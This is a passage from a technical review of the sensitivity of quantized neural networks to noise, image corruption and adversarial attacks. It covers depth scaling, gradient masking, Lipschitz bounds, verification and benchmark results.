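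η_c ≈ 1.45/G

so a network with G = 5 should reach its floor at η = 0.29. The constant had a standard deviation of 14% and ranged from 1.17 to 1.81 (leaving out one poorly trained network), so individual predictions can be off by about 25%.

The gap between the scores of the top two classes had surprisingly little effect on the noise floor. Tarawneh changed the median gap by a factor of up to five by altering the training labels, but the noise floor moved by at most 16%. Kundu and colleagues, by contrast, expect a network with larger gaps to tolerate more error.

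If G is proportional to D^ρ, the formula predicts that the noise floor is proportional to D^(−ρ). The 95% confidence intervals for the predicted and measured exponents overlapped in 12 of the 13 trained architectures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. In nine of the 13, ρ was between −0.12 and 0.09, so a prediction that depth makes no difference would have been almost as accurate. The other four, and the GPT-2 family of language models, test the formula better:

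| Architecture | Predicted exponent (ρ) | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fully connected, width 32 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Fully connected, fixed residual scale | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Convolutional, layers initialised as the identity | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Plain convolutional, normalised after each convolution | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| GPT-2, 12 to 48 layers | −0.57 | −0.53 |

A positive exponent means that deeper networks tolerate less noise. The only mismatch is the plain fully connected network, and its two values are closer at width 128, at 0.47 and 0.53. The normalised convolutional network counts as a match only because its confidence intervals are wide. In GPT-2, the noise floor rose from 0.146 at 12 layers to 0.301 at 48, but the deeper models are also wider, so depth may not be the cause.

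The nine exponents near zero include those of most of the convolutional networks and all three kinds of vision transformer. Depth did little or no harm in these networks. In networks that normalise the input of each residual branch, a likely reason is that the main signal grows from block to block while each branch's output stays about the same size, so each later block changes the signal by a smaller proportion.

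The formula is only valid if G is the same at different small noise levels. Tarawneh checks this by dividing G at η = 0.002 by G at η = 0.01, which should give about 1. Two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, failed with ratios of 1.87 and 1.56. But passing the check doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Pythia-410M had a ratio of 1.01, but its noise floor was 0.126, more than 2.5 times the 0.049 that the formula gives.

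Tarawneh leaves the input unchanged, so G does not measure sensitivity to the input. G grows with depth because more layers mean more sources of noise. Under the assumption behind the √D law, a single disturbance reaches the output at the same relative size however many layers it passes through, so perturbing only the input would cause no growth with depth. In a low-bit network, however, the input change also alters the rounding errors in later layers, which can add new disturbances throughout the network. Tarawneh's experiments don't measure how strong this effect is.

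### Why average growth is slower than the worst case

Exponential bounds and square-root growth can both be correct for the same network. The Lipschitz constant describes the direction that a layer stretches most, and other directions may shrink. Take a layer that acts on four perpendicular directions, stretching one by a factor of 1.5 and multiplying the other three by 0.764. Its Lipschitz constant is 1.5. But a perturbation in a random direction keeps its root-mean-square size, because

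(1.5² + 3 × 0.764²) / 4 = 1

Over ten such layers, the largest possible growth factor is 1.5¹⁰, or 57.7. A perturbation grows this much only if it leaves each layer pointing exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches. If the layers are oriented at random, the typical growth factor is 1.

Independent errors also add up more slowly than in the worst case. Ten errors of 0.01 add up to 0.1 if they all point the same way, but to only about √10 × 0.01 = 0.032 if their directions are unrelated. This kind of addition produces error that grows with the square root of depth.

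Tarawneh's measurements fit this explanation. He rounded plain fully connected networks to six bits and separated the error at each layer into a part inherited from earlier layers and a part the layer added. The inherited part grew by a factor of 1.01 to 1.05 per layer, which compounds to at most 1.63 over ten layers. The two parts were almost uncorrelated, whereas *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) reports that new errors partly cancel inherited ones in a pretrained language model.

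The contrast is even greater for residual branches scaled by 1/√D. If each branch has K = 1/√D, the worst-case factor is (1 + 1/√D)^D, which is about 36 for 16 blocks and 1,900 for 64. If each branch's response is instead at right angles to the perturbation, their squared lengths add and the growth is at most (1 + 1/D)^(D/2), or about 1.6 at either depth.

An attacker controls only the input, not the rounding errors or the direction of the perturbation at every layer, but can follow the gradient of the loss to find an input change that the network as a whole amplifies strongly. Adversarial perturbations should so come closer to the worst case than random noise does, as they did in the layer measurements by Liao and colleagues. A network whose noise tolerance doesn't depend on depth could still become easier to attack as it gets deeper.

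### What depth costs in bits

The number of extra bits a deeper network needs depends on how much each bit reduces the rounding error. If the quantizer sets its range by the largest value (the min–max rule), an extra bit halves the step size. Tarawneh also tests a rule from learned step size quantization (LSQ), which makes the step proportional to the average absolute value divided by √(2^b), where b is the number of bits. Each extra bit then reduces the step only by a factor of √2, because the extra levels also widen the range.

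Let b_c be the number of bits at which accuracy falls halfway to chance. If the noise floor is proportional to D^(−α), then

b_c = (α/γ) log₂ D + C

with γ = 1 for the min–max rule and γ = 1/2 for the LSQ-style rule. At α = 0.5, doubling the depth costs half a bit under min–max and one bit under the LSQ-style rule. Going from 8 to 64 layers is three doublings, which costs 1.5 or 3 bits.

In the plain fully connected networks, each doubling of depth required 1.24 more bits under the LSQ-style rule, close to the predicted 1.31. A convolutional network that normalised the input of each branch needed between 2.5 and 2.7 bits at every depth from 8 to 64. In a vision transformer with branches scaled by 1/√D, the number of bits needed fell from 3.0 at 2 layers to 2.3 at 32. At these bit widths, the networks have already lost half of their accuracy above chance, so a usable network needs more bits.

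Two predictions for convolutional networks were off by about 0.3 bits per doubling of depth. The plain network normalised after each convolution was predicted to need 0.27 fewer bits but needed 0.03 more. The network with unscaled residual branches needed 0.30 extra bits instead of the predicted 0.04. Training the unscaled network for twice as long reduced the increase to 0.08 bits, so poor training of the deepest versions explains most of that discrepancy. Gaussian noise is also an imperfect substitute for rounding error, which did up to about twice as much harm as Gaussian noise of the same size in the CIFAR-10 networks.

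### Training with noise helps deep networks less

Tarawneh also trained networks with noise. This roughly doubled the noise floor in shallow networks, but the benefit shrank with depth and had disappeared by 24 layers in plain fully connected networks. The exponent α rose from 0.70 to 1.02 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and from 0.73 to 1.06 on MNIST, increases by factors of 1.47 and 1.45. In a vision transformer, the gain fell from a factor of 2.0 at 2 layers to 1.67 at 16.

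Tarawneh calls this a paradox of quantization-aware training, but the evidence comes from training with Gaussian noise, not with simulated rounding. Insufficient training also explains some of the effect. In a 64-layer convolutional network, noise-aware training brought no gain after 15 epochs (passes through the training data) but raised the noise floor by a factor of 1.44 after 30.

Noise-aware training reduced G by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 at every depth Tarawneh examined in the plain networks. The benefit to the noise floor still varied with depth, because the product η_c·G, about 1.45 in ordinary networks, became smaller in deep noise-trained ones. At 24 layers it was only 0.59 times its value without noise-aware training, which cancelled the benefit of the lower G. Deep noise-trained networks therefore react less to small noise but break down sooner as the noise gets large. G describes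 only small noise, so it can't explain this breakdown, and Tarawneh leaves the cause open.

### Two nearly identical inputs

Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Quantized Deep Networks*, do follow two inputs through layers with rounded activations, but in untrained networks. They consider very wide fully connected networks with random weights, where a fixed formula gives the correlation C between the two inputs' activations from one layer to the next. With one-bit activations of −1 or +1 and no bias terms, the formula is

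C_next = (2/π) arcsin(C)

Two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.9999 have a correlation of 0.99 after one layer, 0.91 after two and 0.35 after five.

The slope of this formula is infinite at C = 1, so the more similar two inputs are, the larger the factor by which the next layer increases the difference between them. This agrees with the single-step analysis, in which rounding enlarged the smallest shifts the most. Blumenfeld and colleagues prove that this slope is infinite for any finite number of levels. With a continuous activation function, suitable initial weights can keep similar inputs similar through many layers.

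The separation doesn't continue without limit. In the one-bit network, the correlation of every positively correlated pair falls towards zero, until the activations no longer show which inputs were similar. A network that loses this information becomes very hard to train. For activations with N evenly spaced levels, Blumenfeld and colleagues estimate the greatest trainable depth as

L_max ≈ 3(N + 1)^1.82

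The predicted limit on trainable depth is about 56 layers for two-bit activations, 160 for three-bit and 520 for four-bit. In experiments on MNIST, the depth at which training began to fail matched the theory up to a constant factor. Random rounding, sometimes proposed as a remedy, lowered the limit.

The limit applies to networks trained from random weights with rounded activations, so it doesn't directly apply to post-training quantization. The theory also leaves out residual connections and batch normalization. Blumenfeld and colleagues expect that residual connections, with suitable initial weights, could preserve the similarity between inputs beyond this depth.

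## How is sensitivity measured in a low-bit network?

Most comparisons of low-bit and full-precision networks use the output. They measure how far it moves, how often the predicted class changes, or how many answers are wrong. These measures can rank the same two networks differently, and some common measures describe something other than sensitivity to the input. The normalised layer distance and Tarawneh's amplification G, both introduced above, measure perturbations inside the network.

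### Output variance under random noise

The simplest test is to add fresh Gaussian noise to an input many times and compute the variance of the network's output. *In-Distribution Consistency Regularization Improves the Generalization of Quantization-Aware Training* (Pang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used this test to compare a full-precision ResNet-18 with low-bit versions on CIFAR-10.

Low variance under random noise is weak evidence that a network can withstand attacks, because random noise is a mild test. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the classifier has ten logits, so near any image the logits respond to at most ten independent directions of change. If the network is roughly linear over such short distances, a perturbation in the most sensitive direction moves the logits at least √(3072/10), or about 17.5, times as far as typical noise of the same length.

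In a low-bit network the variance also depends heavily on the input's position. The earlier one-number functions show this when noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to x. The variance of f(x) = 1.3x is 0.017 everywhere. The variance of f_q, which rounds x to the nearest integer and multiplies by 1.25, is practically zero at x = 1.0, because the noise almost never reaches a rounding threshold. At x = 1.4 the noise crosses the threshold at 1.5 about 16% of the time, and the variance of f_q is 0.21, twelve times that of f. A fair comparison therefore needs many inputs. It also needs several noise levels, because rounding enlarges small shifts by a larger factor than large ones. Pang and colleagues don't give a noise level when they describe their test.

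Variance also leaves out any shift in the average. At x = 1.4, the noise raises the mean output of f_q from 1.25 to 1.45. The mean squared distance from the clean output, 0.25 here, is better to report because it includes both the spread and the shift. Both measures depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit quadruples the variance without changing any prediction, so the result should be divided by the variance of the clean logits across images.

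### KL divergence and flips

Measuring a low-bit network's sensitivity means comparing its output on an input, f_q(x), with its output on a slightly changed input, f_q(x + δ). KL divergence and the flip rate can both measure this difference. They can also measure the difference between f_q(x) and the original network's output, f(x), which is the comparison most compression studies make.

The two measures can disagree completely, as two made-up predictions with two classes show:

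| Probabilities before | Probabilities after | KL divergence | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.46 | No |

The second change has more than 500 times the KL divergence of the first, but only the first changes the answer. A high flip rate may mean that the outputs move a lot or that many inputs are near a tie. KL divergence also depends on which prediction is the reference. Swapping "before" and "after" in the second row gives 1.18 instead of 0.46, so values from papers that use opposite conventions can't be compared directly.

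### Error on corrupted images

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, giving 75 damaged copies of each test image. The usual score averages a network's error rate over the severities and then over the corruptions. Before the second average, each corruption's error is often divided by that of AlexNet, an old reference network, so that the hardest corruptions don't dominate. Every network gets the same images, which makes comparisons easy to repeat.

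The score is useful in practice because it measures how often the network is wrong in bad conditions, but it mixes sensitivity with mistakes that the network already makes on clean images. Suppose network A gets 10% of clean images and 40% of corrupted images wrong, and network B gets 40% and 64% wrong. B has the higher error on corrupted images, but A's error increases more, by 30 points against 24. Relative to accuracy on clean images, B does worse again, with a 40% drop against 33% for A. Low-bit networks often start with a higher clean error, so papers should report it next to the corrupted error.

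### Accuracy under attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps:

x_(t+1) = P(x_t + η · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)))

Here η is the step size, and P moves the image back inside the permitted range around the original. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, allow a change of up to 8 colour levels per pixel and take 20 steps of size 2. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly.

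Accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attack, because PGD may miss a harmful perturbation that exists.

The ranking of networks can also depend on attack strength, and a test at only one strength would not show this. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that 2-bit and 4-bit networks were more accurate than a 32-bit one under weak attacks, but that their accuracy fell more steeply as the attacks got stronger.

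A network that barely beats guessing can even have the highest accuracy under attack. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, attacked six versions of EEGNet, a small network that works out from brain signals which of four movements a person is imagining. The version with 70% of its weights removed had the highest accuracy under attack, 24.01%. But its clean accuracy was only 25.96%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. The full-precision version fell from 57.39% to 22.83%. Rehman and Shafique rightly treat the pruned version as broken, not robust.

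### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the gradients lead the attack in a useless direction. In the second case, called gradient masking, the harmful perturbations still exist and a different method can find them.

Lin and colleagues reproduced a defence that rounds activations after a tanh function, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. They used ResNet-18 with 2-bit activations and trained it on attacked CIFAR-10 images, a method called adversarial training. A white-box attacker, who can compute the network's own gradients, attacked each network with projected gradient descent (PGD). A black-box attacker made adversarial images on a separate VGG-16 network and transferred them.

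| Network | Clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

Judged by the white-box column alone, tanh rounding makes the network 20 points more robust. But a white-box attacker has strictly more information, and could simply use the black-box attacker's images. White-box accuracy should therefore be the lower of the two, as it is in the other rows. In the tanh row it is 9.46 points higher, so at least 9.46% of the images had harmful perturbations that the white-box attack missed. The network's true accuracy against a capable attacker can't be above 61.57%, which is already below the full-precision network's black-box score. (Lin and colleagues write that the black-box attack succeeded less often than the white-box one, but their table has it the other way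 round.)

The shape of tanh probably explains this. Its slope is 1 at zero but only 0.0099 at an input of 3, so three tanh layers in a row with inputs of 3 shrink a gradient to about a millionth of its size. The ReLU6 network had the same bit width and training but the usual order of scores, so Lin and colleagues blame tanh rather than the rounding.

Masking also occurs without low-bit rounding. In another test by Lin and colleagues, a Wide ResNet trained on FGSM images scored 94.18% against a white-box FGSM attack, nearly matching its 94.55% on clean images. Its black-box accuracy was 51.65%, but that figure may be a misprint because it also appears in another cell of the table. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies networks for reading votes, found zero gradients in trained networks and traced them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

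### Checks for masking

Transferred images are the cheapest check. Rehman and Shafique turn it into a number, the transfer efficiency:

TE = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A value of 1 means transferred images do as much damage as a direct attack, and a value above 1 is a sign of masking. In Lin and colleagues' table, the formula gives 0.54 for full precision, 0.65 for ReLU6 and 1.9 for tanh. Rehman and Shafique ran the same check in both directions between full-precision and 8-bit versions of EEGNet and got 0.994 and 0.997.

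A low transfer efficiency doesn't rule out masking, because the transferred images may be a poor match for the target. This happened in tests by Bernhard and colleagues when images were transferred between networks with different bit widths.

Gradient-free attacks query the network and look only at its outputs. SPSA, one of those Bernhard and colleagues use, estimates a useful direction by comparing outputs at nearby points. Such attacks can fail too, since rounding can make the outputs at nearby points identical. Square Attack avoids slopes altogether by searching at random. Gupta and Ajanthan ran it on binary versions of ResNet-18, whose weights are all −1 or +1, and compared it with their own attack:

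| Binary parts of the network | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 26.98% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
| Weights and activations | 8.57% | 21.45% | 0.03% |

In the first row, Square Attack reveals the masking. In the second row, it is less effective than PGD, so a researcher who stopped there would have missed that the network had almost no real robustness. In another example, a binary VGG-16 had an accuracy of 78.01% under PGD, 59.26% after 20 random restarts, and 0.01% with rescaled logits.

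Rescaling the logits works because it keeps the gradient from being rounded to zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are two classes and the correct logit leads by 110. The other class's probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so it is rounded to zero. Then p equals y, every pixel's gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying the logits by 0.1 reduces the lead to 11 and raises the probability to about 0.00002, which is enough to give each pixel's gradient a sign. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the logits, so the network's predictions stay the same.

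Gupta and Ajanthan choose the factor from the slopes of the network or the curvature of its loss. A poor choice can weaken the attack. With a fixed factor of 0.1, an adversarially trained binary network kept 54.22% accuracy under PGD instead of 41.34%. They also found no masking in binary ImageNet networks that kept the first and last layers in floating point, so binary weights don't always cause it.

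If rounding blocks the gradient, the attacker can replace rounding's derivative with a surrogate, such as the straight-through estimator or a smooth curve. This requires a simulation of the network, which may differ from the network on the device. Rehman and Shafique compared the two by running their 8-bit networks on an Nvidia edge computer. The device and the simulation gave the same prediction for about 98% of attacked signals with EEGNet and 95% with a second network.

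Accuracy should also never rise when the attacker may make larger changes, because the smaller changes are still allowed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that VGG-16 violated this rule. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks passed the same check despite being masked, so no single check is enough. The safest score counts an image as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under every attack.

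### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the output can change relative to a change in the input, in any direction, so it doesn't depend on finding a good attack. Calculating a network's exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Most papers compute an upper bound instead.

The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that if f stretches distances by at most a factor of K and g by at most a factor of M, then applying g after f stretches them by at most a factor of MK. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, also known as the spectral norm.

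The product of the layers' constants, like the worst-case growth with depth, is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the bound is about a million and the true constant is still 1. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, call this bound "highly conservative". Luo and colleagues note that some papers inflate the bound further, by a factor of 4 per layer, because they use a constant of 1 for the sigmoid activation when the correct value is 1/4.

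A global constant covers all inputs, and a local one covers only a region around a given input. The function max(0, 10x − 50) has a global constant of 10, but it is flat below x = 5, so its local constant there is 0. Xu and Sivaranjani compute an upper bound for a ball around an input by working out how steep each activation function can get within that ball. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of layers. For very small balls, the bound comes close to the slope that automatic differentiation gives at the centre. That slope isn't a safe bound itself, since the function may be steeper elsewhere in the ball.

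These methods have a basic problem with low-bit activations. Xu and Sivaranjani assume that each activation function has a limited slope, but a rounding function has jumps. Their bound therefore applies to the full-precision network, or to one with only its weights rounded. Automatic differentiation with straight-through gradients gives the slope of the smooth function that replaces rounding. A more meaningful measure is the largest ratio of output change to input change over perturbations of a stated size. This ratio is finite and describes the real network, although searching for it gives only a lower estimate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses a milder version of the same problem, which arises in ordinary computer arithmetic.

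### Eigenvalues of the Hessian

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a small distance r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about λr²/2, so a weight error of a given size raises the loss more when the eigenvalue is larger. Pang and colleagues compare the 50 largest eigenvalues of full-precision and low-bit versions of ResNet-18 and treat smaller values as a sign of better generalisation.

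The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian measures sensitivity to the weights, not to the inputs. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x) and has one training example, x = 1, with target 1 and loss (f − 1)²/2. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, the largest eigenvalue is 2. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, it is 100.01, about fifty times larger, but the two networks give the same output for every input and so respond identically to a perturbation of x.

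Sensitivity to input changes is related to sensitivity to weight changes, because any change to an image affects the network's output for that image in the same way as some change to the first layer's weights. But each image needs a different weight change, whereas the Hessian describes the effect of one weight change applied to all images. Rounded activations also lack useful derivatives, so the Hessian's eigenvalues again depend on the smooth function substituted for rounding.

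### Proven bounds

Verification gives a guarantee for every input in a region. Robustness verification checks whether the predicted class can change anywhere in the region, while quantization error verification bounds how far f_q can be from f there. The second is more useful here because if the error always lies between l and u, the interaction term can't exceed u − l.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, replaces each number with a range and calculates the range of every later result. For example, a network might have an input x between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden neurons h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, 3x), and an output h₂ − h₁. The low-bit version rounds each hidden value to the nearest integer.

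| | Full precision | Low-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Range of h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1 |
| Range of h₂ | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1 to 2 |
| Calculated output range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| True outputs | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 or 1 |

Subtracting the two calculated ranges bounds the error between −1 and 1. The true error is always between −0.5 and 0.5, so the bound is valid but twice as wide as necessary. At full precision, the calculation combines the smallest h₂, at x = 0.4, with the largest h₁, at x = 0.6, although both neurons receive the same x. This loss of information repeats in every layer.

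Zonotopes record how values depend on a shared input. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) write each value as a centre plus multiples of variables that range from −1 to 1. With x = 0.5 + 0.1ε, the full-precision neurons are 1 + 0.2ε and 1.5 + 0.3ε, and their difference is 0.5 + 0.1ε, which has the exact range 0.4 to 0.6. Rounding adds a new term, 0.5ε′, unless all of a neuron's possible values round to the same integer, as they do for h₁. The rounded h₂ becomes 1.5 + 0.3ε + 0.5ε′, so the low-bit output lies between −0.3 and 1.3. Debbas and colleagues treat the full-precision and low-bit networks separately, which gives an error between −0.9 and 0.9. In a second version, they also require the rounded value to stay between 1 and 2, which tightens the error bound to ±0.6.

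They tested both versions on ten aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. The comparison was with the faster, symbolic stage of QEBVerif. These are the average widths of the proven error ranges:

| Input may vary by | Plain zonotope | With constraints | QEBVerif, symbolic stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.012 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
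| ±0.023 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| ±0.051 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| ±0.102 | 1108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

A wide range can result from a loose method rather than a large error. For inputs that vary by ±0.074, both zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, so they showed almost nothing about the effect of precision. At ±0.023, going from 10 bits to 6 increased QEBVerif's bound from 2.8 to 34.3, but the constrained zonotope's only from 3.7 to 5.1, so the apparent effect still depended on the method. These bounds are therefore unsuitable for ranking bit widths by sensitivity.

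Exact methods avoid the looseness by encoding the rounding as a problem for a solver. Debbas and colleagues describe such methods as computationally demanding and hard to apply to larger networks. They list *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2024), which uses integer linear programming, and *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), which uses a logic solver. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) covers a different threat, changes to the stored bits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) addresses the problem that a proof about a network may not hold for its deployed version.

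### Measuring the interaction term

None of these measures separates inherited sensitivity from the interaction term when researchers apply it to the two networks independently. A paired measurement can, and it needs only four forward passes per input:

1. Start with the full-precision network f and the low-bit network f_q made from it. If f_q had extra training, give a copy of f the same training without rounding and use that copy as f. Otherwise the effect of the training will look like an effect of quantization.
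2. Apply the same δ to both networks, using the same noise sample or the same corrupted image. For attacks, make one set of perturbations on f and another on f_q, and run both networks on both sets.
3. Record the logits f(x), f(x + δ), f_q(x) and f_q(x + δ). Subtract the mean from each set of logits, so that a shared offset doesn't count.
4. Compute the inherited change a = f(x + δ) − f(x), the low-bit change b = f_q(x + δ) − f_q(x), and the interaction term i = b − a.

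The lengths of these changes satisfy

‖b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖i‖² + 2a·i

The last term is positive if the interaction reinforces the inherited change and negative if it opposes it. If perturbations and quantization errors interact constructively, as Huang and colleagues claim, a·i should be positive on average. An average near zero would mean that the interaction behaves like unrelated noise, which still makes ‖b‖ larger.

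The lengths of a and b alone put only loose bounds on the length of the interaction term i. If ‖a‖ = 1.0 and ‖b‖ = 1.1, ‖i‖ could be anything from 0.1 to 2.1.

Predictions should be paired in the same way. Suppose both networks classify 1,000 clean images correctly, and the perturbation makes only f_q fail on 60 of them and only f fail on 40. The error rates differ by 2 percentage points, but exactly one network fails on 100 images. Reporting both counts shows how often the outcomes differ as well as the net difference in error.

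The measurement should cover several sizes of δ and several bit widths. Repeating it with only the weights rounded, then with only the activations rounded, would show how much each contributes to the interaction term.

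## Are low-bit networks more sensitive than full-precision ones?

Under natural corruptions, low-bit image classifiers usually lose more accuracy than full-precision ones, at least at four bits and below. Published results on deliberate attacks are mixed. Most results that favour low-bit networks come from attacks that rounding can misdirect or attacks designed for a different network.

### Corrupted images

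The largest recent gap is for ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. Cha, Kwon and Lee tested it on ImageNet-C in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026). The full-precision network got 55.6% of the corrupted images right, and a W3A3 version made by PTQ got 28.4%. Some of this 27.2-point gap must already exist on clean images, but Cha and colleagues report that corruption reduced accuracy 1.7 times as much at W3A3 as at full precision.

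We can use that factor to roughly split the 27.2-point gap. Full-precision networks of this type usually score 80 to 85% on clean ImageNet, so corruption lowers this network's accuracy by about 24 to 29 points and its W3A3 version's by about 41 to 50. On this estimate, 17 to 21 points of the gap appear only under corruption.

Low-precision weights are enough to cause extra damage. Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, rounded the weights of DeiT-S, a smaller vision transformer, to four bits and left the activations alone. These are its accuracies on clean images and on four corruptions at the highest severity:

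| Images | Full precision | 4-bit weights | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.85% | 78.94% | 0.91 |
| Low contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | 5.62 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | 4.30 |
| Shot noise | 30.36% | 26.30% | 4.06 |
| Impulse noise | 32.82% | 28.92% | 3.90 |

This comparison used the hardest corruptions, so the average loss over all 15 is probably smaller. A change of visual style had a similar effect. DeiT-S scored 96.38% at both precisions on the styles it was trained on, but 4-bit weights lowered its accuracy from 68.59% to 64.57% on sketches, which were not in its training data. No activation crosses a rounding threshold in these networks, so the drop must come from the small errors in the weights.

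The same experiments included ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but most of its weights evidently stayed at full precision. Its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, while that of DeiT-S shrank from 84.2 to 26.2 MB. ResNet-50's loss of only 0.15 points under impulse noise is therefore almost no evidence of how sensitive 4-bit convolutional networks are.

Training history also affects how much accuracy a network loses to quantization. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) compares four small vision transformers that share one architecture. After 4-bit PTQ, clean accuracy fell by 11.9% and 14.4% in the two trained on the standard ImageNet, and by 16.5% and over 17% in the two first trained on a larger version of it. All four held up fairly well at six and eight bits. Two networks with the same layers and bit width can therefore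 have lost quite different amounts of accuracy before a corruption test begins.

The general pattern has at least one exception. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (2025) cites a study on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in which lower-bit networks did better than floating-point ones under several kinds of disturbance.

### How much of the damage was there already?

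The ImageNet-C experiment by Xiao and colleagues helps to separate the effect of corruption from the handicap on clean images. Besides EATA, they tested a similar adaptation method called TENT. Several of their printed differences are wrong, so the last column here is a recalculation from the error rates and the printed clean-image losses of 4.03 and 10 points:

| Method and precision | Error on corrupted images | Increase over full precision | Increase on clean images | Extra loss |
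|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, full | 69.69% | – | – | – |
| TENT, W4A4 | 75.69% | 6.00 | 4.03 | 1.97 |
| TENT, W2A4 | 80.86% | 11.17 | 10 | 1.17 |
| EATA, full | 65.90% | – | – | – |
| EATA, W4A4 | 72.80% | 6.90 | 4.03 | 2.87 |
| EATA, W2A4 | 78.12% | 12.22 | 10 | 2.22 |

Between 58% and 90% of the loss, measured in percentage points, was present without any corruption. The extra loss under corruption is only 1.2 to 2.9 points, and it doesn't grow when the weights go from four bits to two.

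The loss from quantization looks much larger on corrupted images than on clean ones when it is measured as a share of correct answers. A full-precision ResNet-18 gets about 70% of clean images right, so a loss of 10 points removes one correct answer in seven. On corrupted images under TENT, the full-precision network gets 30.31% right and the W2A4 version gets 19.14%, a loss of 11.2 points, or more than one correct answer in three. A loss of one in seven would have been only 4.3 points. Neither scale is obviously the right one. A network with few correct answers has fewer points to lose, which can hide extra sensitivity, but it also has more images near a tie between classes, where any error does more harm.

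The adaptation also complicates the comparison, because it may repair some of the damage that corruption does to a low-bit network, or it may work less well at low precision and widen the gap. The ViT-B network above was not adapted, which may partly explain why its extra loss is so much larger. Its lower activation precision and different architecture could also contribute.

### Does the quantization error itself grow?

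A low-bit network can lose more accuracy to corruption than a full-precision one even when the interaction term is small or zero. Suppose quantization lowers the correct class's lead by exactly 1 on every image, clean or corrupted. If 5% of clean images have a lead between 0 and 1, quantization lowers accuracy on clean images by 5 points. If corruption shrinks the leads so that 15% of images fall in that range, quantization lowers accuracy on corrupted images by 15 points. The interaction term is zero because the quantization error is the same on every image, but the accuracy loss from quantization triples.

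Cha and colleagues explain their result in a similar way. They write that corruption doesn't increase the quantization error, but that the same error changes more answers because the leads are smaller. Xiao and colleagues disagree and argue that corruption makes the calibrated ranges wrong and increases the error.

The effect of corruption on quantization error depends on how the activations move. If corruption pushes them beyond the quantizer's range, clipping increases the error. If it squeezes them into a narrower band, the error stays about the same size but becomes larger relative to the differences between activations. Cha and colleagues observed this narrowing in a W6A6 network. On severely corrupted images, a fifth of the channels lost at least half a bit of resolution, so their values covered at most about 70% as many levels as before. Floating-point numbers avoid most of this loss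 because the spacing between them shrinks as the numbers get smaller.

An error of constant size can still change direction, however, so even the account by Cha and colleagues leaves room for an interaction term.

They also tried to undo the drift by moving each channel's mean and spread part of the way back to their values on clean images. This raised accuracy by 3.8 points at full precision and by more than 6 points at every low precision they tested, so only the difference, a little over 2 points, can be specific to low precision. That is small compared with the estimated 17 to 21 points at W3A3, but they corrected only the last four blocks and the classifier's input, so drift in earlier blocks may account for more.

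### Random noise

In the Gaussian-noise test by Pang and colleagues, the output of a low-bit ResNet-18 trained with LSQ had a higher variance than that of the full-precision network. They conclude that quantization amplifies variance, which the even-spread formula predicts for small random shifts.

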